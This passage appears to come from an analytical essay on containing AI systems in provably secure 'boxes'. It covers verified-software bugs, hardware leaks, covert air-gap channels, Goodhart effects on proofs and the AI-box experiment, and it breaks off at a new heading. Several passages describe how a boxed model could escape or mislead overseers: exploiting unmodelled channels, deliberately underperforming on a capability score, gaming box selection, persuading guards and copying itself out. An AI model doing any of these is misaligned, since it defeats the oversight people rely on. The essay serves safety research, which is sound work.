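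Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. One of these also let a client smuggle extra commands into a single request, because the unverified code that read requests misidentified where each one ended. This matters for an AI box because Moon and Varshney's containment layer has a similar piece of unverified code, which turns the model's text into typed actions.

The tool bugs are more alarming, although the developers fixed them. A packaging mistake made IronFleet's prover crash, and when it crashed, the build tool reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood. Dafny, the verifier that Moon and Varshney later used, reported that it had found no errors if a user interrupted it. Moon and Varshney checked that verification fails when it should, which would probably catch a tool that passes every program but might miss one that malfunctions only occasionally.

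In Verdi, code generated from a verified function could also use up a server's memory and crash it if another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it might carry out the same request twice, and the changed program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a specification bug, replying that their definition of correctness had never ruled it out.

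The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. They warn against comparing bug counts, since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Still, protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that verified code does well because a programming mistake survives only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

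The CompCert results are strong evidence that proof prevents errors in the code it covers. The distributed systems show that this protection stops where verified code meets unverified code, and a hostile program would probably look for flaws there first.

### Hardware that leaks

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. Both let a program learn the contents of memory it has no permission to read, which chip designers and kernel developers had assumed the processor's memory protection prevented. Moritz Lipp and colleagues reported reading protected memory through Meltdown at up to about 500 kilobytes per second, and Paul Kocher and colleagues reported about 10 kilobytes per second for Spectre. Even at the slower rate, a program could read a 256-bit encryption key in about three milliseconds. A boxed system could use either flaw to learn a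 password belonging to the machine that confines it, though neither flaw sends data out of the building.

These flaws belong to a wider class of timing channels, which arise because a processor keeps traces of recent work to speed up later work. If two programs take turns on one processor, the first can affect how fast the second runs, even if they share no memory. *Can We Prove Time Protection? (2019)* explains that the original seL4 verification does not model time and so can't rule out these channels.

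Ge (2018) argued in *Time Protection* that an operating system should separate programs in time as it already does in memory, and built this into an experimental version of seL4. Sison describes two ways to do this for each piece of shared hardware. The kernel can give each program its own part, which works for large caches. Otherwise it must clear the hardware between programs and start the next one only at a fixed time. The wait is necessary because the time clearing takes can depend on what the previous program did. If clearing takes between 20 and 80 microseconds, the kernel must always allow the full 80, or the next program could learn something about the previous one from the delay.

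This worked in part. Ge tested one x86 platform and two Arm platforms, and Sison reports that all of them lacked a way to clear some of the shared hardware. In some cases the hardware could not be turned off either, so some timing channels were impossible to close. These results contradict the assumption that a careful enough kernel could always separate programs on ordinary processors.

Since then researchers have also changed the processor. Sison's group worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, an open platform that now has an instruction to clear all the shared hardware within a processor core and wait until a set time. Cheshire also has a cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and clear separately. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on seL4's existing information-flow proofs, in which each group of programs already has fixed time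 slices. The full proof was still in progress in 2026. It will assume that the hardware does what its makers promise, so engineers will still have to test the chip.

In an AI box, this is most promising for the small message-checking computer described earlier, which could run on a simple processor designed for time protection. The work doesn't cover the graphics chips that the AI model needs.

Confidential computing addresses a different threat. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and it signs a statement of which software is running. A developer who rents computers from a cloud company might rely on that statement to confirm that the right box is in place. In 2025 researchers showed that Battering RAM, a device costing about $50, could defeat this protection on Intel and AMD server processors if somebody placed it between the processor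 and the memory. In TEE.fail, another team used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that sign the statements. These attacks disproved the assumption that memory encryption would withstand somebody with access to the memory connections. Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to stop this kind of physical attack. A boxed model can't install a device on the circuit board, but a thief or a dishonest technician can, so these findings bear more on the upkeep premise than on coverage.

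### Blind search and unmodelled physics

Everyone who found these flaws understood computers very well. Two experiments with evolved circuits suggest that such understanding isn't always necessary.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to configure 100 logic cells in a small corner of a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Designers usually do this with a clock, which Thompson didn't provide. A computer generated many random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and produced the next generation by copying and altering the best ones. After several thousand generations, one circuit could tell the two tones apart.

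The final circuit relied on a few cells with no wired path to the output. When Thompson held them in one state, performance got worse. Designers treat these chips as switches that affect each other only through wires, and that assumption was false for this circuit. The circuit also became unreliable outside the range of temperatures in which it had evolved.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a stranger case in 2002. They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. One circuit scored well by picking up radio signals from nearby computers and passing them on, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. Bird and Layzell had assumed any oscillation they measured would come from the circuit itself.

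Neither search used a plan or any knowledge of physics, but both got a score from the real hardware after every attempt. A model in a well-built box might never get feedback on whether an attempt to signal had worked, which would leave it much less to learn from. A model that trains or runs many experiments inside the box gets feedback about the box itself, and could find effects by chance that the designers left out.

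### Proving fragments

Most sandboxes in use have no full proof, and a complete one may take years. One alternative is to verify only the parts that look most dangerous, as Blain (2026) proposes in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*. The paper responds to an incident in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model broke out of a sandbox during an exercise in which Anthropic had told it to try. It presents COBALT, a tool that searches C and C++ code for arithmetic that can go wrong. Blain works for the firm behind the tool.

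One of his examples is a program that needs memory for *n* items of 16 bytes each. It stores the total size, 16*n*, as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 2<sup>32</sup> − 1. If *n* is 2<sup>28</sup> or more, the total wraps around to a smaller number, and the program reserves too little memory. COBALT passes this arithmetic to Z3, an automated solver, which finds a value of *n* that causes the error. If the programmer requires *n* to be at most 2<sup>28</sup> − 1, the largest possible total is 2<sup>32</sup> − 16, and Z3 proves that the error can't happen.

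The proof is correct, but it covers only one multiplication. It doesn't show that every part of the program respects the limit on *n*, or that the rest of the code is safe. Blain says his examples are "minimized, self-contained reductions" of the code and leave out guards elsewhere in the program, so the tool may flag an error that can never occur in the full program. He hasn't measured how often that happens on large codebases.

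The tool does find real faults. The developers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, confirmed one of Blain's findings the day he reported it and later merged a fix, though the fault has no confirmed security impact.

Blain's claim about the Mythos escape is much weaker. He argues that COBALT would have been expected to find the flaw beforehand if the flaw was an arithmetic overflow that matched a pattern the tool covers, and if the sandbox's source code was available in a suitable form. Anthropic hasn't published how the model got out, and Blain treats outside accounts of an overflow as unverified. The incident is therefore not evidence that the tool would have prevented it. It is reasonable to use such a tool on a sandbox, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that the whole box is secure.

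### Does the gap defeat the argument?

Some engineers think the gap between model and machine rules out proof-based AI safety. They argue that mathematicians prove things about symbols, and that nobody has ever proved how a machine will behave in the physical world. NASA's engineers used formal methods on a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. These methods ruled out certain design errors but did not prove that the rover would land safely. A guarantee against a dangerous virus or a misleading message would be harder still, because it would require a model of human bodies or societies and detailed data for that model.

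This is a serious objection to the more ambitious proposals of Tegmark and Omohundro, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably makes nothing harmful. It is a weaker objection to a box, because the model of a box only has to describe what crosses a boundary that the designers chose and can simplify.

Another part of the critique applies fully to boxes. Even if a proof about a machine is correct, somebody has to check that the machine in the rack matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits, no faulty parts and nothing added. A perfect check might mean taking the machine apart, and technicians would have to repeat it after every repair. So anyone relying on the proof also needs physical inspections and has to trust the inspectors.

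Defenders of proof reply that it leaves engineers much less to check. The seL4 Foundation says that engineers who know the assumptions can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. The distributed systems support this, since their bugs were in interface components that typically had only a few hundred lines. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test such components automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs. But a shorter list of things to check helps only if it is complete, and engineers who can list the assumptions a proof uses still have no such list of the physical effects its model leaves out.

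Designers can sometimes limit a physical effect without modelling it in detail. The usual example is an air gap, which means keeping a computer physically disconnected from every network. Relying on an air gap alone assumes that a computer without a network connection can't send data, and Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have shown that this assumption is false. In 2014 they used radio emissions from a disconnected computer to send 13 to 60 bytes per second to a phone up to seven metres away. In 2015 they used heat to pass up to eight bits per hour between computers placed side by side.

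In these experiments the researchers also controlled the receiver. A laboratory can keep phones and other computers out of the room, put the machine inside a metal enclosure and filter its power supply. Engineers can use a transmitter stronger than anything the computer could imitate to measure how much the enclosure weakens radio signals across a range of frequencies. This is a physical version of over-approximation, because the result doesn't depend on which program is running. The measurement has a margin of error and covers only the kinds of signal that somebody thought to test, but for known kinds of emission it can be very good evidence.

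### Running the system on encrypted data

In 2010 Paul Christiano proposed a box that would make most leaks useless instead of trying to block them. The AI would run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. If Enc(*x*) is the encrypted form of *x*, a computer without the key can use Enc(2) and Enc(3) to produce Enc(5). In principle, it can turn Enc(*x*) into Enc(*f*(*x*)) for any calculation *f* with a fixed number of steps.

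In a box, *x* would be the AI's program and its question, and *f* would run the program for a set number of steps. The machine doing the work would handle only encrypted data and would perform the same sequence of operations whatever the AI was thinking, so the AI could not send a message through the length of the run. The machine might still leak data through its radio emissions or a flaw in its processor, but the data would look like random numbers to anyone without the key. A separate, trusted computer would hold the key and decrypt the final answer. Christiano had in mind an answer that a trusted checker could verify, such as a design with a proof of its safety.

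The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require a complete list of the large machine's physical channels. Its main drawback is that it is slow. In 2011 Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi reported that a basic maintenance step in an early version of the method took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the level of security. By 2017 other researchers had a scheme that could evaluate one logic gate in about 13 milliseconds. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token. Each operation would need many gates, but even with one gate per operation, a single processor core would take about 80 years per token. Schemes that pack many numbers into each encrypted message are much faster, but encryption would still slow a large model enormously.

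Even if these schemes needed little extra computation, they would have other problems. Their security depends on mathematical problems that experts believe, but haven't proved, to be hard. The computer with the key needs its own box because it handles the decrypted answer. Researchers, who may be running the AI to study it, couldn't watch its reasoning or read its logs without decrypting them. The network-attacking model's target computers would have to run under the same encryption.

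## Goodhart's law applied to a box

Effects that a formal model leaves out matter much more if a program can reach them by optimising, and not only by accident. Goodhart's law is the main reason to expect that it can. According to this law, anyone who optimises hard for a stand-in tends to end up in the cases where the stand-in differs from the real goal.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, if a ministry judges schools by exam results, teachers drill exam technique, and the results improve more than the pupils' knowledge does.

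*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) states the idea more exactly. Let G(*s*) be how good a situation *s* really is, and let M(*s*) be its score on some measure. Someone who can't see G accepts only situations whose M is above a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when selecting situations this way destroys the statistical link between M and G.

### Four ways a measure fails

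Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, and all of them can affect a box.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a laboratory has 200 designs for a box and hires attackers to work on each for a week, which gives every design a security score. Each score (M) is the design's real security (G) plus some luck. The top scorer is probably a good design that also had a lucky week. If luck varies as much between designs as real security does, and both follow a bell curve, a design that scores 20 points above average can be expected to be about 10 points above average in real security. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless, because the top scorer is still the best choice.

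In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to conditions in which the old relationship between a measure and its target no longer holds. Memory chips rarely make errors in ordinary use, and an engineer might take that error rate as a measure of how well a chip protects a box's data. But on many chips, a program can flip bits in one row of memory by rapidly and repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, an attack known as Rowhammer. Ordinary programs almost never do this, so the error rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how well the chip protects data from a hostile program.

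Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between a measure and its goal. For example, boxes with less unverified code tend to be more secure, so a developer might lower the number of unverified lines by moving 2,000 of them into a supplier's library that isn't counted. The count falls, but the box is no more secure.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Suppose the laboratory runs a model in several boxes and keeps the one with the fewest alarms. A model with the goal of escaping and information about this selection rule can set off alarms in the secure boxes and none in the box with a hole, so the laboratory keeps the box with the hole. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the cobra effect in this category. It is named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding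 them. A laboratory that paid its engineers for every flaw they found in a box would give them a reason to add some.

A theorem, unlike a statistical regularity, stays true under any amount of pressure. But pressure can break the link between the property the engineers proved and the safety they wanted.

### The argument against a proved box

Applied to that link, Goodhart's law gives an argument in four steps:

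1. Developers use the proved property as a stand-in for safety.
2. The property and safety differ somewhere, so some behaviour satisfies the property in the model but does harm in the world.
3. A strong optimiser in the box, or a developer selecting designs that pass, is drawn to where the two differ.
4. So confidence in the box fails when the boxed system is most capable, which is when the developer needs it most.

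The first step is true of anyone who relies on a proof. The second is hard to deny for a physical machine, since even the seL4 Foundation says its hardware model omits some channels. But the argument works only if a program can exploit a difference between the machine and its model. A cosmic ray, for example, can flip a bit and take the machine outside its model, but a program can't cause a cosmic ray.

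The third step combines two mechanisms. One is a search by the boxed system. As long as the theorem is true and the machine behaves as the model describes, every forbidden act fails. So if a forbidden act ever succeeds, it relies on something the model leaves out, and a system that learns from success will use it again.

The other mechanism can operate even if the AI system isn't hostile. Engineers find it easier to prove things about simple models, and one way to simplify a model is to leave things out. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory considers 100 designs, each with its own formal model. Twenty of the models include everything that matters, and 80 omit something serious. The engineers finish proofs for 10% of the complete models and 50% of the incomplete ones, which gives them 2 proofs about complete models and 40 about incomplete ones. Serious omissions are present in 80%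 of all the models, but in about 95% of the models with a proof.

The vacuous specification in Moon and Varshney's experiment, which passed every check because it restricted nothing, is a small real example of this. Developers can reduce the problem by having one team write the model and another do the proof, and by not letting the second team remove anything from the model to make the proof easier. They should also count and report failed attempts, because outsiders need to know if a laboratory tried 20 models before the one it proved.

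### How much a stronger system gains

The fourth step is a claim about how risk grows with capability, and some invented numbers show how much depends on the kind of evidence. Suppose a laboratory relies on a test that wrongly passes one harmful behaviour in a million. If the system makes *n* independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is

*1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ*

With a thousand tries this is about 0.1%, and with a million tries it is about 63%.

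Against a proof, trying more behaviours inside the model gains nothing, because the chance of success is zero each time. All the risk lies in what the model omits:

*risk = chance of an exploitable omission × chance that the system finds it*

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model omits something exploitable. The table compares the two boxes as the system gets stronger, using only illustrative figures.

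| Boxed system | Tries | Chance of getting past the test | Chance of finding an omission if there is one | Chance of getting past the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Middling | 100,000 | 9.5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Strong | 1 million | 63% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Very strong | 10 million | Over 99.99% | 100% | 5% |

The risk does rise with capability, as the argument claims, and in this example it is 90 times higher for the strong system than for the weak one. But "confidence fails" is too strong a conclusion for the proved box. A developer who was 95% sure that the model had no exploitable omission can stay 95% sure that the box will hold, however capable the system is, so the risk can't exceed 5%. The test, by contrast, offers almost no protection against a capable enough system.

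A lot then depends on the 5%, which nobody knows how to measure. A laboratory can estimate a test's error rate by feeding it harmful behaviours and counting how many the test passes, but it has no similar way to count omissions that nobody has noticed. For a new box, 5% may well be optimistic, because Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in and around three verified systems. If the laboratory had also selected its design as in the earlier example, the figure would be about 95%, and a strong system would escape about 86% of the time.

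The figures for the test assume that the system can fail any number of times. If the laboratory permanently shuts the system down after the first behaviour that the test rejects, the chance of a harmful behaviour passing falls back to about one in a million. A strict limit on failures is therefore very valuable, but it is hard to enforce during training, which consists of trying things repeatedly and reinforcing whatever scores well. A system with its own copy of the test could also practise on it without its failures being counted.

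A clean record is limited evidence that a box is secure. If the weak system runs in the proved box for its whole life and never gets out, the chance of an exploitable omission falls only from 5% to 4.95%, because the system would probably have missed it. If the strong system never gets out, the chance falls to about 0.5%. So a laboratory learns almost nothing about a box by running weak models in it, and can learn a lot only by running strong ones, which is riskier. Even the 0.5% assumes that the strong system would use any way out it found and that somebody would notice. A system that found one and saved it for later would leave the same clean record.

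### Systems that don't push

All these figures are based on the assumption that the boxed system is looking for a way out. One objection is that many systems aren't. A program that translates documents has no use for a covert channel, so it doesn't search for gaps in the model and could find one only by luck.

This is a good reply for many systems, but it requires the developer to make an assumption about the system inside, and a proved box was attractive partly because its proof needed none. A system can also end up outside the model without wanting to leave. The evolved circuit that relayed radio signals from nearby computers had no aims, and it relayed the signals because they raised its score. If a boxed model can finish its task more easily by going through a gap, training it to succeed at the task can likewise lead it to use the gap.

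Another objection is that a limited optimiser may never reach the gap. A heat channel like the one Guri and colleagues demonstrated, which carries eight bits an hour, could send about one bit during a ten-minute run. A developer can limit the number and length of runs, the memory carried between them and the feedback the model gets. These limits lower the chance of finding an omission, and the developer can apply them without knowing what the omission is.

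### When to stop optimising

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit can sometimes come with a proof. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains an agent by rewarding its actions. The reward is usually a proxy for something the developer can't specify exactly.

The researchers built small artificial worlds, including grids up to 14 squares across and random networks of up to 512 states. For each world they drew a true reward at random, made a series of proxies increasingly unlike it, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose at first and then fell, as Goodhart's law predicts.

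To see why the fall happens, suppose an automated agent can spend up to ten hours a day improving a box, either by fixing known flaws or by searching for unknown ones. The developer's score gives 2 points for an hour of fixing and 1 for an hour of searching, but the real benefit is 1 for fixing and 2 for searching. The agent starts by spending two hours on each and six hours idle, and training changes its behaviour in whatever direction raises the score fastest.

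| Stage of training | Hours fixing | Hours searching | Score | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| The day is full | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

While the agent has idle hours, it can do more searching and more fixing, so the score and the real benefit rise together. Once its day is full, it can raise the score only by spending less time searching and more time fixing, which lowers the real benefit.

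Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls in their experiments in much the same way. They treat an agent's behaviour as a point in a many-sided region, whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state. A reward is a direction in that region, and the angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and the agent starts away from the edges, both rewards rise at first. When the agent reaches an edge, it has to turn, and each turn may lead it away from the direction of the true reward.

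Their remedy is to stop early. Let *R* be the proxy reward and let *θ* be an upper limit on the angle between it and the true reward. The developer should stop training as soon as

*gain in proxy reward ÷ size of the change in behaviour < ‖R‖ sin θ*

where ‖*R*‖ is the length of the proxy reward when written as a vector. In the example, ‖*R*‖ is about 2.24 and the angle is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 2.24 while the day fills up and 0.71 after that. The rule therefore stops training when the day is full and the real benefit is 14.

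In the researchers' own experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world. The rule also depends on a correct value for *θ*. If the developer in the example wrongly believed that the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.39, training would continue to the end and the real benefit would fall to 10. Karwowski and colleagues say that if the supposed limit is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The agent still avoids the fall if the limit is higher than necessary, but it loses reward.

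This answers the claim that optimising a proxy must end badly, but it helps less with a box. For a proved box, the equivalent of *θ* would be a limit on how far the proved property and real safety can diverge, and finding that limit is as hard as establishing the coverage premise. The developer can also stop only the optimisation they control, such as training. A trained model searching for a way out during a run won't apply the rule to itself.

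Another common way to limit optimisation is to penalise a model for moving too far from the model it started as. Developers usually add this penalty when they train a language model on a score learned from human ratings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that whether the penalty works depends on how common very large errors in the score are. If they are rare enough, optimising under a weaker penalty can produce as much real value as the developer likes. If they are more common, some versions of the model reach arbitrarily high scores with no more real value than the original.

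### The case for a general limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are much more pessimistic than Karwowski and colleagues. They argue that a general-purpose AI system always differs from what its developer intended, for two reasons. The written objective doesn't capture everything the developer wants, and training never produces a system that satisfies even that objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are limited.

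Whether more optimisation helps depends on the error, *ξ* = M − G. A very high score can come from a very high real value or from a very large error. Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work that distinguishes three cases. If very large errors are rarer than very high real values, more optimisation keeps helping. As large errors become more common relative to very high real values, more optimisation first stops helping and then does harm, because raising the score lowers the real value. Nobody can write down G, so nobody can work out in advance which case applies or when the harm will start.

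They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the error can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out. They also argue that strong optimisation favours systems that resist or get round restrictions, because restrictions rule out some high-scoring behaviours. This applies directly to boxes. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation itself, either by stopping training early or by keeping models too small to optimise further.

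Maier and colleagues argue convincingly that nobody can locate the danger point in advance for a system with a very broad objective. Their claim that harm is the default is weaker. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and not knowing which case applies is no reason to assume the worst one. In four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, performance on the true objective did not fall, although the simulated worlds were tiny and contained no restrictions for an agent to get round. Both groups would stop optimisation early, but Karwowski and colleagues need an estimate of the proxy's error to know when, and Maier and colleagues think no such estimate is available for general-purpose systems. Maier and colleagues' own proposal has the same difficulty, because a developer who can't locate the danger point can't tell how far from it to stop.

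The results about large errors also apply less directly to a proof than to training, because a property such as "no message leaves except through the approved channel" is either true or false, with no score to maximize. The results still apply to training the system inside the box, and to any part of the box that its developers judge by a score, such as an estimated leak rate.

### The extinction-level version

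In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider the most extreme form of the law, "extinction-level Goodhart's law". This is the hypothesis that almost any goal leads to human extinction if an AI system pursues it to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true. They call this the weak version because it concerns only what happens as optimisation increases without limit. Someone could accept it and still think AI fairly safe, because no real system will optimise that hard.

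They set out a representative argument for the hypothesis:

1. People can't specify their values exactly, because ideas such as "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. A system with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as a resource.
3. Humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption would kill them.
4. Restrictions on what the system can do will, by default, fail if it is powerful enough.

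Kovarik and colleagues illustrate the last step, which concerns boxes, with a powerful robot that has been useful for answering hard questions. Its owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The researchers give four ways around such a restriction, which together challenge three of the containment argument's four premises.

| Way round the restriction | What the robot does | Premise that it attacks |
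|---|---|---|
| Acting through people | Offers someone power in return for following its instructions | Policy |
| Acting through tools or copies | Hacks a nearby computer over WiFi and uploads a copy of itself | Coverage |
| Disabling the restriction | Rubs out the chalk | Upkeep |
| Doing something nobody foresaw | Finds an unknown trick that makes its overseer lift the order | Coverage or policy |

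This is a useful checklist, but it is weak evidence that well-built boxes fail. A chalk circle doesn't physically restrain anything. A system can't upload a copy of itself without a connection, or disable a kernel without a flaw in it. Kovarik and colleagues say only that restrictions fail "by default" and don't try to prove that every restriction can be bypassed.

The claim that for every box, some level of capability defeats it is much weaker than the claim that a single level of capability defeats every box. If only the weaker claim is true, developers can keep building better boxes as systems improve, though they may not do so fast enough. If the stronger claim is true, boxes stop being useful once systems reach that level, however good the boxes are. Goodhart's law supports at most the weaker claim, because it gives a reason to think that a strong enough system will find a gap if a box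 has one, but no reason to think that a single level of capability is enough for every box.

### What a model must contain

The main contribution of Kovarik and colleagues concerns formal models. In their opening example, Alice has built a rocket and Bob thinks it will miss the Moon, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A flat drawing with a few speeds and distances might be enough to settle this, and Alice and Bob don't need a perfect model of the solar system. But a model in which the Moon stands still is useless, because Bob's objection can't come true in it.

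They apply the same test to models of AI risk. A model has to meet five conditions to help anyone evaluate the argument for the extinction-level law. They give examples of models that fail each one.

| Condition | A model that fails it |
|---|---|
| Its designers tried to make it reasonably accurate | Chess, as a model of medieval war |
| The things people care about are not built in as simple labels | A world with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
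| The system can alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre whose contents never change |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| There is at least one of the four ways round restrictions | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

To meet the last condition, a model needs at least one of four features: other agents or processes that respond flexibly to what the system does, a way for the system to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or effects the designer doesn't know about.

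To prove anything rigorously, a team of outstanding experts must also be able to find near-optimal strategies in the model and show that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker meet this requirement. The real world meets the other five conditions but not this one. Each of those five makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may well be too complicated for anyone to analyse.

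In *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of companion posts, Kovarik conjectures that, with some caveats, the extinction-level law is false in every environment simple enough for formal analysis. A toy example makes this plausible. Suppose one square of a grid has a button that kills everyone. To write the model down, the designer has to specify which square it is. The designer can then copy that specification into the system's goal as a huge penalty, and the system will avoid the button. In the real world, nobody has a complete specification of disasters to copy, so the law may still be true there even if it is false in every model that people can analyse.

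### A model in which nothing can escape

The same problem can make a containment proof worthless. Suppose engineers model a boxed system with three states: idle, thinking and answering. They prove that the system never reaches an escaped state, whatever program it runs. The proof is correct but trivial, because the model has no escaped state, and it would still be correct if the real computer had an open internet connection.

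A proof is evidence that a box is secure only to the extent that the proof would have failed if the box were insecure. Suppose, for illustration, that a new box has a 20% chance of a flaw that the formal model of the box can represent and, independently, a 5% chance of one that it can't. The chance of at least one flaw is 24%. A correct proof rules out the first kind, which leaves a 5% chance of a flaw. If the model can't represent any flaws, the engineers get a proof whether or not the box is secure, and the chance stays at 24%.

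Engineers can find out which kind of proof they have by adding a known leak to the design and checking whether the proof still goes through. If it does, the model can't represent that kind of leak. Something close to this check happened by accident with seL4, when an attempted proof exposed the channel through deleted access tokens. The seL4 model could therefore represent that kind of leak, but it can't represent timing channels, so the proof would still go through if engineers added one.

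A model of a box can be simpler than a model of extinction because it only has to describe what crosses the boundary. It can leave out people and use "forbidden event" as a simple label, so a proof about the box doesn't establish the policy premise. But the model does need to treat the box's own parts as things a program might change. seL4's model allows for a kernel bug that lets a program overwrite the kernel's memory, and the proof shows that no such bug exists. That model treats the hardware as fixed, so it can't represent an attack like Rowhammer.

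Effects that the designers don't know about are the hardest to include in the model. Over-approximation covers every combination of the modelled actions, including ones that no human would think of, but it can't cover types of action that are missing from the model.

### Whether the worry can be tested

Kovarik and colleagues conclude that models simple enough to analyse may be unable to show the danger, and that experiments may require building increasingly powerful AI, which would itself be dangerous if the danger is real. They suggest that extinction caused by AI might therefore be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk exists.

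A sceptic could give little weight to a worry that no model or safe experiment can support. Kovarik anticipates this reaction, writing that many people doubt the risk precisely because nobody has described it rigorously. He replies that a good formal model of the risk may be exceedingly hard to build even if the risk is real. If so, the lack of one is only weak evidence that AI is safe. It isn't evidence of danger either, and Kovarik takes no position on the law itself.

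The paper also gives some reasons for optimism. The weak law is a threat only if extremely powerful optimisation is achievable, and it may not be. A model that is too rich for proofs can still be useful for experiments. Researchers may also be able to split the question into smaller, independent parts and study each with a manageable model.

One reader of Kovarik's online post about *Extinction Risks from AI* objected that literal extinction is an odd outcome to study, because it depends on questions such as whether aliens would trade resources for human minds. Kovarik replied that the choice of outcome matters little, since the point is to work out which properties a model needs. Another reader pointed out that the argument, taken literally, also requires a model to represent how other powerful AIs might bargain over humans' survival. The paper had never claimed that its conditions were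 enough to make a model informative.

Containment is one of the smaller parts that researchers could study separately, and much of it is testable. A laboratory can measure how much radio noise escapes from an enclosure. It can hide a known channel in a box and see whether its reviewers find it. It can also put a harmless program in the box, let a team of attackers control the program, and pay them if they get a message out. No experiment covers every possibility, so these tests can't rule out an escape route that nobody has thought of. But if several independent teams fail, the laboratory has some reason to lower its estimate of the chance that one exists. How far to lower it depends on how much better than those teams the boxed system might be.

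## Harm through permitted outputs

Attackers who try to get a message out of a box are testing its walls. But the approved channel lets messages out by design, and people read them and act on them. The policy premise requires that this cause no unacceptable harm, and a proof about the walls does not support that premise.

### Chalmers's dilemma

In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers considered what could happen if machines learn to design better machines, which then design even better ones. One precaution he examined was to run such machines only in a simulated world from which nothing can leak. He concluded that such a world is impossible, or at least pointless, because people gain nothing from a system they can't observe, and observing it lets out information that can influence them.

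An operator therefore has to choose between a box with no output, which is useless, and a box with some output, which a clever system might exploit. Chalmers also suggested restricting what the system can learn about people, as well as what they can see of it, because a system that knows nothing about people has little basis for influencing them. He thought this might at least slow the system down. Developers of language models give up most of this protection by training their models on an enormous amount of human writing before putting them in any box.

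One reply to the dilemma is that some uses need very little output. Suppose the developer of the network-attacking model only wants to know how capable it is. The box contains 20 target servers, and a counter records how many of them the model breaks into. The only output is a number from 0 to 20, which is less than 5 bits, but it gives the developer much of the information they wanted.

Even this number can lead to harm. A model that deliberately broke into only 3 servers would get a reassuring score, and the developer might then release it with few safeguards. The harm would come from what the developer had decided to do if the score was low, so anyone who judges whether an output is safe to permit has to know what people will do when they see it.

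### The AI-box experiment

Some people think a human guard solves the problem, because the guard can always refuse to let the system out. In 2002 Yudkowsky challenged people who held this view to a game in which he played an AI in a box and the other player was the gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to take part in the conversation but could refuse to open the box for any reason or none. Yudkowsky wasn't allowed to offer real money or other rewards outside the game. Both players agreed to reveal only the result.

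Yudkowsky reported that the first two gatekeepers, who had small sums at stake, let him out. He later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two, and then stopped. He hasn't published the transcripts or explained how he won.

If his reports are accurate, they refute the claim that no attentive person could ever be talked into opening the box, but they support little else. The five games were not a fair sample, because the gatekeepers were volunteers from a small community and losing posed no real danger. Even in a fair sample, three wins out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work on a guard who had a real AI to contain.

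The two losses show only that two people resisted one human, and a machine might be much more persuasive. The game also tests a poor arrangement, in which a single guard talks freely with the system for hours and can open the box alone. A laboratory could require two people to agree before the box is opened, or give the person who reads the answers no power to change the box.

### Measured persuasion

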